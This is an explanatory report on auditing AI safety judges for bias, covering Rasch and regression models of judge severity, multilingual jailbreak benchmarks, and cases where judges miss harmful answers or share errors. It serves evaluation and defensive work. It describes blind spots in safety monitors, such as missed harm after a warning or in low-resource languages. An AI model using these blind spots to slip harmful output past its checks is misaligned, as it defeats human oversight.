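The following invented audit uses the three types of answer from the acetaminophen example, with 200 answers of each type. The judge evaluates every answer twice, once with each question. The policy requires that the user can understand the answer.

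| Type of answer | Technical question: harmful, according to people | Technical question: flagged by the judge | Plain question: harmful, according to people | Plain question: flagged by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical and complete | 20 | 27 | 60 | 61 |
| Plain and complete | 20 | 27 | 20 | 27 |
| Plain but missing the limit | 160 | 146 | 160 | 98 |
| All | 200 | 200 (33%) | 240 | 186 (31%) |

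In the first row, the judge flags more than twice as many answers when the question is plain because the technical answers are more harmful to people who can't understand them. The judge isn't biased here, since it catches 90% of harmful answers and raises false alarms on 5% of harmless ones with both questions. In the third row, people found the same number of answers harmful with both questions, but the judge catches 90% of them with the technical question and only 60% with the plain one. This difference is DIF, and it leaves more people with low health literacy without a safe limit.

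An auditor who compared only the overall flag rates of 33% and 31% would miss the problem, because the two effects nearly cancel. If people rated each answer once, without seeing the question, the auditor would wrongly count the first row as bias, so people need to rate each combination of question and answer.

Clinicians can check whether an answer contains the right information, though they don't always agree on what is safe. They are less able to tell whether a patient would understand the answer. Taple and colleagues mention Teach-Back, a method in which patients explain information in their own words. An audit could use Teach-Back with people who have taken a health literacy test. It could also ask them to write the questions, because if researchers wrote them, the result would apply only to imitations of how people with low health literacy write.

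## Statistical models of judges' ratings

A matched-pair audit requires someone to write two versions of every text. Developers more often have existing ratings, in which several judges have scored many texts on several criteria, and the texts about one group differ from those about another. A statistical model can estimate how much the text, the criterion and the judge each contribute to a score, and whether a judge is unusually strict towards one group. Most of these models come from education, where researchers have also used differential item functioning (DIF) to check automated graders.

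### Human and machine scores in a speaking test

*Does BERT Exacerbate Gender or L1 Biases in Automated English Speaking Assessment?* (Kwako, Wan and colleagues, 2023) studied 15,000 pupils who took an English proficiency test in American schools. Each pupil answered three questions aloud, and trained raters scored the recordings. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict those scores from automatic transcripts. They then measured differential item functioning (DIF) by gender and first language in both the human scores and BERT's.

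The researchers matched pupils on reading, writing and listening, which they divided into ten levels. They left out speaking to keep any bias in the speaking scores out of the matching variable. They then calculated the standardized mean difference between groups, in standard deviations. By a common convention, a gap below 0.17 is weak, one from 0.17 to 0.25 is moderate, and a larger one is strong.

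For pupils in grades 9 to 12, the human scores showed moderate DIF by first language, with an average gap of 0.196. The gap in BERT's scores was 0.025 larger (95% interval 0.011 to 0.039), an increase of about an eighth. BERT's scoring did not significantly change overall DIF by gender, or overall DIF among pupils in grades 2 and 3.

Those averages don't show the direction of the gaps. Among the older pupils, speakers of nearly all of the nine other languages scored higher than Spanish speakers with the same level of reading, writing and listening. Among the younger pupils, speakers of Marshallese and Mayan languages scored lower than matched Spanish speakers.

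DIF in the human scores doesn't prove that the human raters were biased. Some pupils speak English better than they read or write it, and this method would count their real advantage as DIF. Comparing the human raters with BERT avoids that problem because both scored the same responses. Accents can't have directly affected BERT's scores because it processed no audio, yet its scores showed no less DIF than the human scores. But BERT was trained on the human scores, so a close match is unsurprising. A language model that only follows a written rubric could differ from human raters much more.

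Later studies have tested such models on essays. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) asked GPT-4o to infer the first language of writers in a dataset of more than 25,000 student essays. GPT-4o's scoring errors for non-native English speakers were larger when it correctly identified them as non-native. Recognising the writers may not have caused the larger errors, since the essays with the most unusual English may be both the easiest to identify and the hardest to score.

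*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) compares 1,100 essays from each of 11 first-language groups and treats unequal accuracy as a form of DIF. Unequal accuracy is a broader problem than DIF, however, because a grader could make larger errors in both directions for one group without giving it lower scores on average.

### The many-facet Rasch model, term by term

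The basic Rasch model predicts a verdict from two things, the harmfulness of the text and the threshold of the criterion. The many-facet Rasch model adds the judge, and it can handle answers with several levels, such as "disagree", "neutral" and "agree". Sachdeva and Boudol write it as

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{level } k)}{P(\text{level } k-1)} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds that a judge chooses one level of answer rather than the level just below it. In their study of hateful comments, higher levels always mean more hateful, and the four terms are:

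- θₙ, the hatefulness of comment n
- δᵢ, the difficulty of criterion i, which is higher for "calls for genocide" than for "disrespectful"
- αⱼ, the severity of judge j
- τₖ, the threshold for moving up to level k, for example from "neutral" to "agree"

Suppose a comment has a hatefulness of 1.2, the criterion has a difficulty of 0.5, the threshold for "agree" is 0.3, and the judge's severity is −0.6. The log-odds of "agree" over the level just below it are 1.2 − 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.3 = 1.0. Raising e to that power gives odds of 2.7, so a judge that picks one of these two levels picks "agree" 73% of the time. For a judge with a severity of 0, the figure would be 60%.

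Severity always lowers the score, so its meaning depends on what a high score stands for. In the hate-speech data, a severe judge flags less because high scores mark hateful content. In essay marking, where a high score means a good essay, a severe judge is harsh. A severe safety judge would also be harsh if it gave its top score to safe answers.

#### Adding the group

To test for differential rater functioning (DRF), the analyst adds one more term:

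$$\ln\frac{P(\text{level } k)}{P(\text{level } k-1)} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k - \beta_{jm}$$

Here m is the group that the comment targets. β is the judge's extra severity for that group, after accounting for how hateful the comments are (θ) and how severe the judge is in general (α).

If β is 0.4 for one group, the log-odds in the example fall from 1.0 to 0.6, and the judge chooses "agree" over "neutral" 65% of the time instead of 73%. The odds ratio is e^0.4, or about 1.5, so the odds that the judge chooses the lower answer are about 1.5 times what its general severity predicts for an equally hateful comment. The judge flags comments about a group less readily if the odds ratio is above 1 and more readily if it is below 1.

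These estimates need a source of θ other than the judges being tested. *CyclicJudge* (2026) notes that any bias shared by all the judges in its panel becomes part of the panel's average.

### Nine language models on a human scale

Sachdeva and Boudol used human ratings as that outside source. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus contains 50,070 social media comments rated by 11,143 people on ten questions. The researchers first estimated the comments' hatefulness and the questions' difficulty from the human ratings alone. They then held those values fixed and estimated the severity of nine language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B.

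All nine models had a lower severity than the median human rater, meaning they flagged comments more readily. GPT-5.4 had the highest severity, at −0.18, and GPT-OSS 120B was at −0.76. With this difference of 0.58 logits, GPT-OSS had about 1.8 times GPT-5.4's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers for the same comment and question. In a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag less readily, with a correlation of 0.52 between severity and a general index of capability.

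The models' ratings differed much less from people's on which comments were worse. A separate scale built from the models' ratings ranked the comments almost as the human scale did, with a correlation of 0.916. Comparing only the rankings would have missed the difference in severity.

#### Which questions the models answered differently

The researchers next added a term for each combination of judge and question. Of these 90 terms, 30 were significant at the 10% level or stricter, compared with about 9 expected by chance. A joint test of all 90 terms strongly rejects chance alone as the explanation. This part of the study used only 70 comments, so it may have missed real differences in the other 60 terms.

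All nine terms were negative for the question "Does this comment contain hate speech?", so the models answered "yes" more readily than their overall severity predicts. The terms were mostly positive for dehumanisation, violence and genocide, so the models gave high ratings less readily on those questions. One comment described violence against disabled people. About 88% of both people and models called it violent, but 75% of people and only one of the nine models (11%) said it called for genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models interpret the severe questions more literally and apply the general label more broadly.

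The general question also shows why agreement between models is weak evidence that they agree with people. The models agreed very closely with each other about hate speech (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.861), but their average agreement with the median human answer was lower on this question than on any of the other nine.

#### Which groups the comments targeted

The DRF analysis used 5,990 comments that targeted 14 groups, which gave 126 combinations of judge and group. Of these, 82 were significant at the 10% level, compared with about 13 expected by chance.

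| Target of the comments | Odds ratios | Compared with the models' overall severity |
|---|---|---|
| Muslims | Below 1 for all nine models | Flagged more readily |
| Jewish people | Below 1 for most models | Mostly flagged more readily |
| Gay people | Above 1 for most models | Mostly flagged less readily |
| Black people | Generally above 1 for more capable models, below 1 for all less capable ones | Flagged less readily by the first set, more readily by the second |

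These directions are relative to each model's own severity. All nine models flagged comments readily overall, so a model could flag comments about gay people less readily than its other results predict and still flag them as readily as people do.

These estimates are also relative to the human ratings. If people rated hatred of Muslims as less severe than it is, a model that rated it correctly would appear too severe. This is a realistic possibility, because Sachdeva and Boudol cite earlier work showing that people rate comments differently when the target is a group they identify with.

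The comments about each group also differ in their slurs, topics and levels of hatefulness, whereas identity-swap experiments change the group and keep the rest of the sentence the same. Some comments had only four human raters, so their hatefulness scores contain more error than those of the 70 comments in the earlier analysis, each of which had more than 200 ratings. When groups differ in average hatefulness, this error can make even a fair judge appear to show DRF. The results are good evidence that the models and the human raters respond differently to these sets of comments, but weaker evidence that the group's name causes the difference.

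#### Reversing the questions

The researchers also reversed the order of the ten questions, so that genocide came first and sentiment last. Most models became more severe, meaning they flagged less readily. The change was significant for the four models with the lowest capability scores: Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B, Grok 4.1 and MiniMax M2.5.

The significant odds ratios ranged from 1.31 for MiniMax to 1.84 for GPT-OSS. An odds ratio of 1.84 corresponds to a rise in severity of 0.61 logits. This rise would reduce GPT-OSS's probability of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers from 50% to 35%, or from 90% to 83%.

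Asking one question at a time also affected some models. The paper describes severity as largely consistent under this change, but MiniMax's severity fell from −0.40 to −1.03. This drop made MiniMax more likely to flag, with an odds ratio of about 1.9, which is a larger effect than reversing the questions had.

#### From posts to chatbot answers

The comments in this study are people's posts, while a safety judge usually evaluates a model's answer to a question. The equation needs little change, since n can stand for an answer and m for the group it concerns. The estimates are much less likely to apply to chatbot answers, because hateful posts often contain slurs and insults, while a polite answer can still give dangerous information. The corpus is also mostly English, and each model rated each comment once.

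A tendency to flag posts about Muslims could cause false alarms on harmless answers about Islam, but the study didn't test this. A developer could have people rate a sample of chatbot answers about the same groups, fit the same model and check whether the group terms have the same signs.

### A pre-registered audit of essay judges

Evidence from essay marking suggests that even a judge's general severity may not carry over from one task to another. *LLM Judges as Raters* is a pre-registered audit. According to the author's own records, the main hypotheses and tests were fixed before the data were collected. Twelve language models marked 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and eleven of them also marked 1,400 English essays.

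On ENEM's 1,000-point scale, the models' average marks differed by up to 219 points, from 189 below the human reference (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 30 above it (Llama 3.3 70B). Yet each model's marks correlated about equally well with the human marks, at 0.47 to 0.56, because adding a constant to every mark does not change the correlation.

#### Differential functioning

An exploratory part of the audit tested whether each judge was equally severe on both sets of essays, after adjusting for differences in the human marks. It flagged five of the 11 judges. Across all 11, the change in severity from one set to the other ranged from −0.84 to +0.42 standard deviations.

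The two sets differ in language, type of essay, rubric and human markers, so these shifts have no single clear cause. But changing only the rubric, from five separate scores to one overall score, shifted the judges' severity on the ENEM essays by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations. A judge's severity on a ten-question survey about hate speech may therefore poorly predict its severity when it gives a single verdict of safe or unsafe.

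Severity also varied with essay quality. On average, the judges marked the weakest fifth of the ENEM essays 62 points above the human reference and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Part of this pattern is an artefact. Some essays are in the top fifth only because a human marker was too generous, and a fair judge would mark those lower.

The English essays allowed a better test because each had two human marks. The author grouped the essays by the first mark and compared the judges' ratings with the second, whose errors should be independent of the grouping. The pattern remained in two of the four sets of essays, disappeared in the third and reversed in the fourth. Where it remained, the judges rated weak writers relatively high and strong writers relatively low. This difference is nonuniform, so no single correction can remove it.

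Neither dataset records the students' gender, race or first language. The audit therefore measures differential functioning across essay sets and quality levels, and can't show whether any judge treated one group of students unfairly.

#### The null results

The first null result concerns the author's expectation that correcting for severity would change which judges agreed best with people. The correction swapped 16 pairs of judges in the ranking, but the largest swap involved a difference of 0.029 in the agreement score, and random corrections could produce differences of up to 0.107. The test could have missed a real effect smaller than about 0.11.

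The author also expected that new versions of a model would change its severity but not its agreement with people. All five version changes altered severity, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5. But four of the five also clearly changed agreement, so the prediction failed. A third prediction, that the judges would be as accurate as a second trained human, held on only one of the four sets of English essays.

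### Bayesian regression from the UK AI Security Institute

Analysts can also test for DRF with ordinary regression software. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of regression models from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. Their main advantage, according to the institute's *LLM judges on trial*, is that a single analysis can evaluate both the tested model and its judge.

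The simplest version predicts a score from who gave it and which model wrote the answer. To check whether judges favour answers from their own model family, Dubois and colleagues add an interaction term, which allows the effect of the grader to depend on the model. Replacing the model with a dialect or another group gives a test for DRF:

$$\phi = \beta_0 + \beta_1(\text{grader}) + \beta_2(\text{group}) + \beta_3(\text{grader}, \text{group})$$

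φ is a continuous score that the model converts into a rating from, say, 1 to 5 by means of estimated cut-points. Invented average ratings show what each term does. A 5 is the safest rating, and the people and the judge rate the same answers.

| | Standard English | Dialect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.0 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Judge | 3.8 | 2.8 | −1.0 |
| Judge compared with people | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.5 |

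People also rated the dialect answers as less safe, so half of the judge's one-point gap may be a real difference. The group term accounts for differences that the graders share, and the grader term accounts for the judge's general strictness. The interaction captures the extra half point that the judge takes off dialect answers, as β does in the Rasch model. The interaction and β have opposite signs because the Rasch model subtracts severity, while the regression adds every term. The real estimates are also in logits rather than rating points, which reduces the problems near the ends of the scale.

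Dubois and colleagues code the judge as +1 and the human as −1, so the grader coefficient is half the difference between the two graders. Their interaction term has a separate value for every combination of grader and model. In the dialect example, the analyst would have to compare four of these values, as in the table, because no single one measures DRF.

The Bayesian approach returns a range of plausible values for each term instead of a single estimate. Dubois and colleagues also describe a hierarchical version, which assumes that graders of the same type resemble each other and uses the data on all of them to improve the estimate for each one. This could also improve the estimate for a dialect that appears in only 30 answers. However, it pulls uncertain estimates towards the average, so it could understate a real bias against that dialect.

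All the data in the paper are simulated, so its examples illustrate the method but aren't evidence about real judges. One example shows what the approach adds to an agreement score. The simulated graders had a Krippendorff's alpha below zero, which means they agreed less than chance would predict. Alpha rose substantially once the researchers removed each grader's estimated severity, because most of the disagreement came from human graders consistently giving higher scores than the automated ones.

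### Consistent judges can still be biased

Other researchers use item response theory to measure a judge's reliability rather than its fairness. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, gave seven judges four versions of the same instructions: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few words replaced by synonyms. They treated the four versions as test items and used the graded response model to estimate the quality of each text the judges rated.

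Their first measure checks whether the relationship between scores and estimated quality stays stable across the four versions. The second, called marginal reliability, compares real variation between texts with the uncertainty of the estimates:

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\theta})}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\theta}) + \overline{\sigma^2}}$$

The numerator is the variance of the estimated qualities, and σ² with a bar is the average squared uncertainty of those estimates. Choi and colleagues treat 0.7 as acceptable. No judge passed both tests on every criterion, though GPT-4o did well on three of the four criteria for news summaries.

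Both measures can look good even when a judge is biased against one group. Suppose a safety judge adds 0.7 logits of apparent harm to every dialect answer under every version of the instructions. The extra harm becomes part of the estimated θ for each of those answers, as it did for the judge that was too strict on all six criteria.

Marginal reliability can even improve when a judge is biased, because the bias can spread the estimates further apart. If the estimates have a variance of 1 and an average squared uncertainty of 0.25, reliability is 0.80. If half of the answers are in dialect and the two groups of answers are equally harmful, the bias raises the variance to about 1.12 and reliability to 0.82.

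Choi and colleagues recognise that consistency isn't enough and compare judges with people in a second stage. GPT-4o passed both consistency tests when it rated whether summaries matched their source. Yet the difference in estimated quality between its highest- and lowest-rated summaries was 1.89 times the difference for human raters. This second stage can reveal a judge that is too strict or lenient overall, but it doesn't compare groups, so strictness towards one group could cancel out leniency towards another.

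Cong and colleagues looked for disagreement in individual cases. Human and machine estimates of the quality of 1,600 summaries had a correlation of 0.372. The correlation was only 0.145 for estimates of how hard each summary was to rate on each criterion. When they kept only expert human raters and the larger models, agreement about quality rose to 0.688 on a similar measure, but agreement about difficulty was only 0.092. Their measure of difficulty doesn't include whether a rating was too high or too low, so it can be used to find cases that need human review but not to tell which group a judge favours.

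Judges can also agree because they all interpret an unclear rule the same way. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), a small panel of language models agreed more closely about Thai bar-exam answers than human examiners did. Most of the difference came from three of the 15 graded cases, where the rules didn't settle how to mark the answer. Without those three, alpha was 0.79 for the models and 0.73 for the examiners. The researchers then tested 26 models, and none reproduced one examiner's reading of the unclear rule. A safety policy with a similar gap could produce the same kind of agreement, which would raise the judges' scores on a consistency test.

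### Why a significant result needs an effect size

Language models can rate thousands of texts cheaply, so a DRF analysis can detect differences too small to matter. Suppose a judge flags 50% of equally harmful answers in one group and 51.25% in another. With 100 answers per group, this gap wouldn't be statistically significant. With about 12,300 per group, the same gap becomes significant at the 5% level. A small sample can also miss a difference that matters. A gap between 50% and 62% could be a serious fault, but it isn't significant with 100 answers per group.

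A statistically significant difference can be small. In Kwako and colleagues' study, BERT's extra DIF was only 0.025 standard deviations, although the probability of seeing a difference that large by chance was about 0.0003. Similarly, the 82 significant terms out of 126 in the hate-speech study are good evidence that differences exist, but the count doesn't measure their size.

Analysts need to decide in advance how large a difference would matter. Dubois and colleagues suggest a "region of practical equivalence", a range around zero that the analyst treats as negligible, commonly 0.18 logits in either direction. If an estimate is 0.10 and its interval runs from 0.05 to 0.15, the effect is statistically significant but negligible. If the interval runs from −0.10 to 0.70, the analyst can't conclude either that the judge is biased or that it is fair. The range should apply to the full difference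 between judge and human, which is twice the coefficient under the paper's coding.

The cut-offs that ETS uses for exam questions are more tolerant:

| Boundary | Logits | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Region of practical equivalence | 0.18 | 1.20 |
| ETS, from negligible to moderate | 0.43 | 1.53 |
| ETS, from moderate to large | 0.64 | 1.89 |

MiniMax's odds ratio of 1.31 for the reversed questions would be outside the first boundary but negligible by the ETS standard. The largest odds ratio that Sachdeva and Boudol found for reversed questions, 1.84, would count as moderate under the ETS cut-offs. Neither set of cut-offs comes from safety research, so the effect on error rates is a better guide. If a safety judge catches 95% of harmful answers in one group and its odds of catching them are lower by a factor of 1.84 in another, it misses 5% in the first group and about 9% in the second.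 For every 10,000 harmful answers, it would pass roughly 380 more as safe in the second group.

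## Safety tests that behave differently between languages

The rating models compare several judges, but a multilingual safety benchmark usually has one judge and many tested models. Analysts therefore treat the prompts as test items, the tested models as test-takers and the languages as groups. If a prompt shows differential item functioning (DIF), the cause could be the translation, the models' training or the judge, because all three affect the recorded result.

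Zhang and colleagues used this design on a large scale. They used MultiJail's 315 prompts, most of which ask for harmful help, in ten languages ranging from English and Chinese to Swahili and Javanese. They tested 16 models from five companies, each with up to four settings for randomness, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in every language, and GPT-5.2 graded all of the roughly 1.9 million answers.

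### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

Zhang and colleagues add three terms for language to the two-parameter model:

$$P(\text{safe}_{ijL}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big)$$

- θ is the general safety of model j, and δ is how much safer or less safe that model is in language L.
- β is the hardness of prompt i in English, and α is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.
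- γ is how much harder language L makes prompts in general.
- τ is the extra hardness of prompt i in language L after allowing for everything else, which makes it the measure of DIF.

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. Suppose a prompt has an α of 1 and a β of −0.5, and a model has a θ of 1.5. The value in square brackets is then 2.0 in English, so the model answers safely 88% of the time. If γ is 0.3 in Bengali and the model's δ is −0.2, the value falls to 1.5 and the rate of safe answers to 82%. If this prompt also has a τ of 1.0 in Bengali, the rate falls to 62%.

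The equation has no term for the judge, so any fault in the judge ends up in one of the other terms.

| What the judge is too strict about | What the fault looks like |
|---|---|
| One subject, in every language | A harder prompt (β) |
| All answers in Thai | A harder language (γ) |
| One model's answers in Thai | A model that is less safe in Thai (δ) |
| One subject, only in Thai | A prompt with DIF in Thai (τ) |

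### Forty anchors and a sparse prior

The verdicts alone can't separate γ from τ, which is the anchor problem again. To fix the scale, the researchers assumed that τ is very close to zero for the 40 prompts that had varied least between languages, and used a "horseshoe" prior for the rest. This prior pulls small gaps almost to zero but leaves large, well-supported ones nearly unchanged. It suits a test in which most prompts behave alike in every language and a few behave very differently.

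That may not describe this test, where the median size of the estimated gaps was 0.46. For a prompt with the average α of 2.72, a gap of that size changes the odds of a safe answer by a factor of about 3.5. The researchers also tried iterative purification, which left no anchors.

To check their method, they simulated data in which they knew which prompts had DIF. The table shows the share of the 40 chosen anchors that had DIF and so should not have been chosen.

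| Prompts with DIF | Harder and easier equally often | Mixed as in the real estimates (59% harder) | All harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 0.9% | 8.8% | 8.1% |
| 40% | 2.4% | 17.3% | 33.8% |
| 50% | 4.2% | 27.0% | 60.4% |

In the bottom right cell, the method does worse than picking prompts at random, which would give about 50%. A judge that was too strict about many subjects in non-English text could produce one-sided gaps like these.

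Two older methods, logistic regression and Mantel-Haenszel, also detected less DIF in the real anchors than in the other candidates. In the logistic regressions, the median chi-square was 20.0 for anchors and 51.8 for the rest. But the median effect sizes were close, at 0.056 and 0.063, so "somewhat more stable" describes the anchors better than "free of DIF".

### Models that were least safe in English

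Of the 61 configurations, 22 gave their highest share of unsafe answers in English, although researchers generally expect models to be less safe in languages with little training data. These 22 were all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. Configurations of the same model behave alike, so it may be fairer to count each model once, which gives 6 of 16.

The result doesn't depend on using English as the reference language. When the researchers refitted the model with each of the other nine languages as the reference, between 19 and 22 configurations were still least safe in English. On XSafety, another multilingual benchmark, 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English, with eight fewer Grok configurations and eight more GPT ones than on MultiJail. The reversal therefore occurs on both benchmarks, but partly in different models.

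Models could also seem safe in Javanese because they didn't understand the question. A second language model checked Grok's answers for signs of this and found them in about 2% of the Javanese, Swahili and Bengali answers. Removing these answers changed the unsafe rates by less than one percentage point.

The prompt-specific gaps were most common in the languages with the least training data. After allowing for the general effect of the language, 44% of the non-anchor prompts were harder in Javanese than in English, 34% were harder in Swahili, and between 17% and 27% were harder in each of the other seven languages. The gaps were also stable, with a correlation of 0.90 between estimates from two halves of the data, but a consistently biased judge would produce stable gaps too.

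### Bad translations and an odd outlier

Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variance in τ. Translations that scored better on four automatic measures had slightly smaller gaps, with a correlation of about −0.10. Native speakers' ratings of 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali prompts were almost uncorrelated with the gaps.

Poor translation can explain little of the overall variance and still matter a great deal for a few prompts. The native speakers rated only 40 of the 945 translations as poor or unintelligible, but prompts with such translations had an average τ of 0.58, compared with 0.13 for well-translated ones. Among the 50 most extreme gaps, the researchers found six severe mistranslations, about three times as many as expected by chance.

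One prompt about car theft accounts for seven of the 15 largest gaps. The Bengali translation is about warming the car instead of stealing it, and GPT-5.2 marked only 43% of the answers safe. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to the mistranslation, but if it had made the question harmless, helpful answers should be harmless too, and a fair judge would mark more of them safe.

There are at least two possible explanations. The models may have inferred the original meaning and given harmful help because the wording seemed innocent, or GPT-5.2 may have marked harmless answers as unsafe. The second is plausible because both safe scores in GPT-5.2's scoring guide describe refusals, so no score fits a helpful answer to a harmless question. The same flaw could affect some English prompts, since GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 as mostly harmless, including one about preventing credit card fraud.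 People who read Bengali could settle this by regrading the answers to the car prompt.

Well-translated prompts can also have large gaps between languages. Native speakers examined 30 prompts with perfect translations and extreme values of τ. They suggested a cultural reason for 12 of the prompts, such as a reference to a US identity number or a request that sounded less threatening in the other language.

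### How well the study checked its judge

Two of the paper's authors graded 300 answers, 30 in each language, and compared their labels with GPT-5.2's. Native speakers assessed the answers in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and the study used Google Translate for the other languages. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded 9,450 answers that GPT-5.2 had graded. The table gives agreement as kappa.

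| Language | GPT-5.2 and people (30 answers) | Three language-model judges (945 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Korean | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Swahili | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| English | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Vietnamese | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Italian | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Thai | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Javanese | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Chinese | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Bengali | 0.73 | 0.68 |

The perfect scores outside English all come from languages in which the graders read machine translations. The three languages graded by native speakers are among the four with the lowest scores. With 30 answers per language, this could be chance, or native speakers could have noticed problems that were hidden by machine translation in the other languages.

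The samples are also too small to measure missed harm. In the larger comparison, GPT-5.2 marked about 12% of answers unsafe. At that rate, a sample of 30 would contain about four unsafe answers. Even a judge that misses half of all harmful answers in Swahili would catch all four in about one of every 16 such samples.

To test whether the judge had caused the DIF, the researchers checked whether the three judges disagreed more on prompts with larger gaps. The average correlation within languages was 0.097, and they concluded that judge disagreement doesn't explain τ well. That is true of the prompts as a whole, but on the 100 with the most extreme gaps, the judges disagreed on 17.7% of safe-or-unsafe verdicts, compared with 9.8% on the rest. Kappa between GPT-5.2 and Gemini was 0.45 for those 100, compared with 0.76. The judge's labels are therefore least certain on the prompts that a developer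 would most want to investigate.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

A disagreement check can't detect a bias that all the judges share. Suppose models give 100 harmful answers to one Thai prompt, and three judges each pass 40 of them as safe. If the judges' errors are independent, their verdicts will be split on about 72 of the answers. If all three pass the same 40, they will never disagree, even though their errors alone make the prompt look much easier in Thai than it is.

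The check also provides little evidence of whether a judge is lenient towards Thai in general, because that leniency would mostly affect γ, while the researchers compared disagreement with τ.

Shared errors are common among strong models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose between two answers for 300 questions from a safety dataset. Their errors had an average correlation ρ of 0.60. The number of independent judges that would provide as much information as n correlated ones is roughly

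$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n - 1)\rho}$$

For these three judges, that comes to about 1.4. Their majority vote was right 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the average single judge. In a different task, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that all nine of its judges were wrong on 5.1% of items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on almost no items. Neither result compares languages.

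### DIF where an answer key does the scoring

Large gaps between languages also appear in tests that have no safety judge. Dhar and colleagues used benchmarks of school mathematics and general knowledge, which have answer keys, and tested whether each translated question was harder or easier than the English version.

| Benchmark | Questions with DIF, on average | Range across languages | Average change in difficulty |
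|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 48.3% | 34% to 63% | 1.14 logits |
| General knowledge | 31.8% | 21% to 69% | 1.50 logits |

Swahili had the highest rate on general knowledge and tied with Telugu for the highest on mathematics. On a question with DIF, the chance of a correct answer changed by about 38 percentage points for a model that would otherwise have had about an even chance. A program that scores answers against a key can fail to recognise an unusual format, but it can't score content leniently, so most of these gaps must come from the translations or from what the models learned in each language.

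The true rates may be lower, because the test used the Rasch model, which can make differences in discrimination look like differences in difficulty when language models are much weaker in one language than in another. All the models tested had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so larger ones might show less DIF.

The paper recommends science questions as more stable across languages because their difficulty rankings are more consistent. Yet science, technology, engineering and mathematics questions had the highest rate of DIF in the general-knowledge benchmark, at 45.1%, compared with 23.5% for the humanities. Both findings can hold because questions can keep roughly the same order of difficulty while many of them shift enough in difficulty to count as DIF.

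Because rates are this high in tests without a judge, a large τ in a safety benchmark doesn't by itself show that the judge is biased. The judge could still be biased, since its bias would add to any gaps the test already had.

### Having speakers regrade the same answers

People who speak the language can separate these causes by checking the translated prompts and regrading the answers the judge graded. In this invented example, a judge and a group of speakers grade the same answers in English and Thai, and the table shows the share each marks unsafe.

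| Who graded what | English | Thai | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, all prompts | 10% | 24% | 14 points |
| Speakers, all prompts | 10% | 17% | 7 points |
| Speakers, accurately translated prompts only | 10% | 14% | 4 points |

Half of the judge's 14-point gap disappears when speakers grade the same answers, so the judge accounts for 7 points. Removing the faulty translations, which are a defect of the test, eliminates another 3 points. The last 4 points remain when the requests are equivalent and people do the grading, so they reflect the models' behaviour. Translating a fixed answer, as Vishnubhotla and colleagues did, also isolates the judge, but it doesn't test how the judge handles answers that models write in Thai.

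Government bodies in Asia, Europe, Africa, Australia and North America ran the largest real exercise of this type among these studies. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how speakers of ten languages regraded answers from two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. When people gave different verdicts to an English answer and its counterpart in another language, the content itself differed in more than 80% of cases, so most of those gaps came from the models.

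The judge had problems of its own. Its labels differed from the speakers' labels in 18.9% of cases in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, while English was among the four languages at 5% or below. The Japanese team published fuller results for 400 answers from each model:

| Tested model | Unacceptable, according to people | Passed by the judge | False alarms | Agreement on acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
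| Model 1 | 81 | 40 (49%) | 0 | 90% |
| Model 2 | 30 | 19 (63%) | 0 | 95% |

For the second model, the judge agreed with people 95% of the time but missed nearly two thirds of the harmful answers. The Japanese graders could see the judge's verdicts, which may have influenced their labels, so the real figures could be worse. These results don't prove DIF, because that would also require knowing how often the judge misses harmful answers in English. The most common cause of disagreement, an answer that opens with a warning and then gives harmful details, occurred in several languages, including English.

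Speakers also found errors more specific to one language. In Farsi, the judge missed refusals unless they came at the start of the answer, even though Farsi speakers may consider a blunt refusal impolite. With a scoring guide that rewards clear refusals, such as the one Zhang and colleagues used, this kind of error could make safe Farsi answers look unsafe.

Regraders need to label the language of each answer, because models don't always reply in the language of the question. In one part of the Japanese exercise, 62% of the outputs were in English, and an auditor who ignored this would mistake the judge's performance on English for its performance on Japanese. Speakers also need a separate label for answers that make no sense. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 marked nearly the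 same number of Swahili answers unsafe, 129 and 133. But they marked 94 and 71 answers invalid, respectively, and excluding those gives unsafe rates of 59% and 55%.

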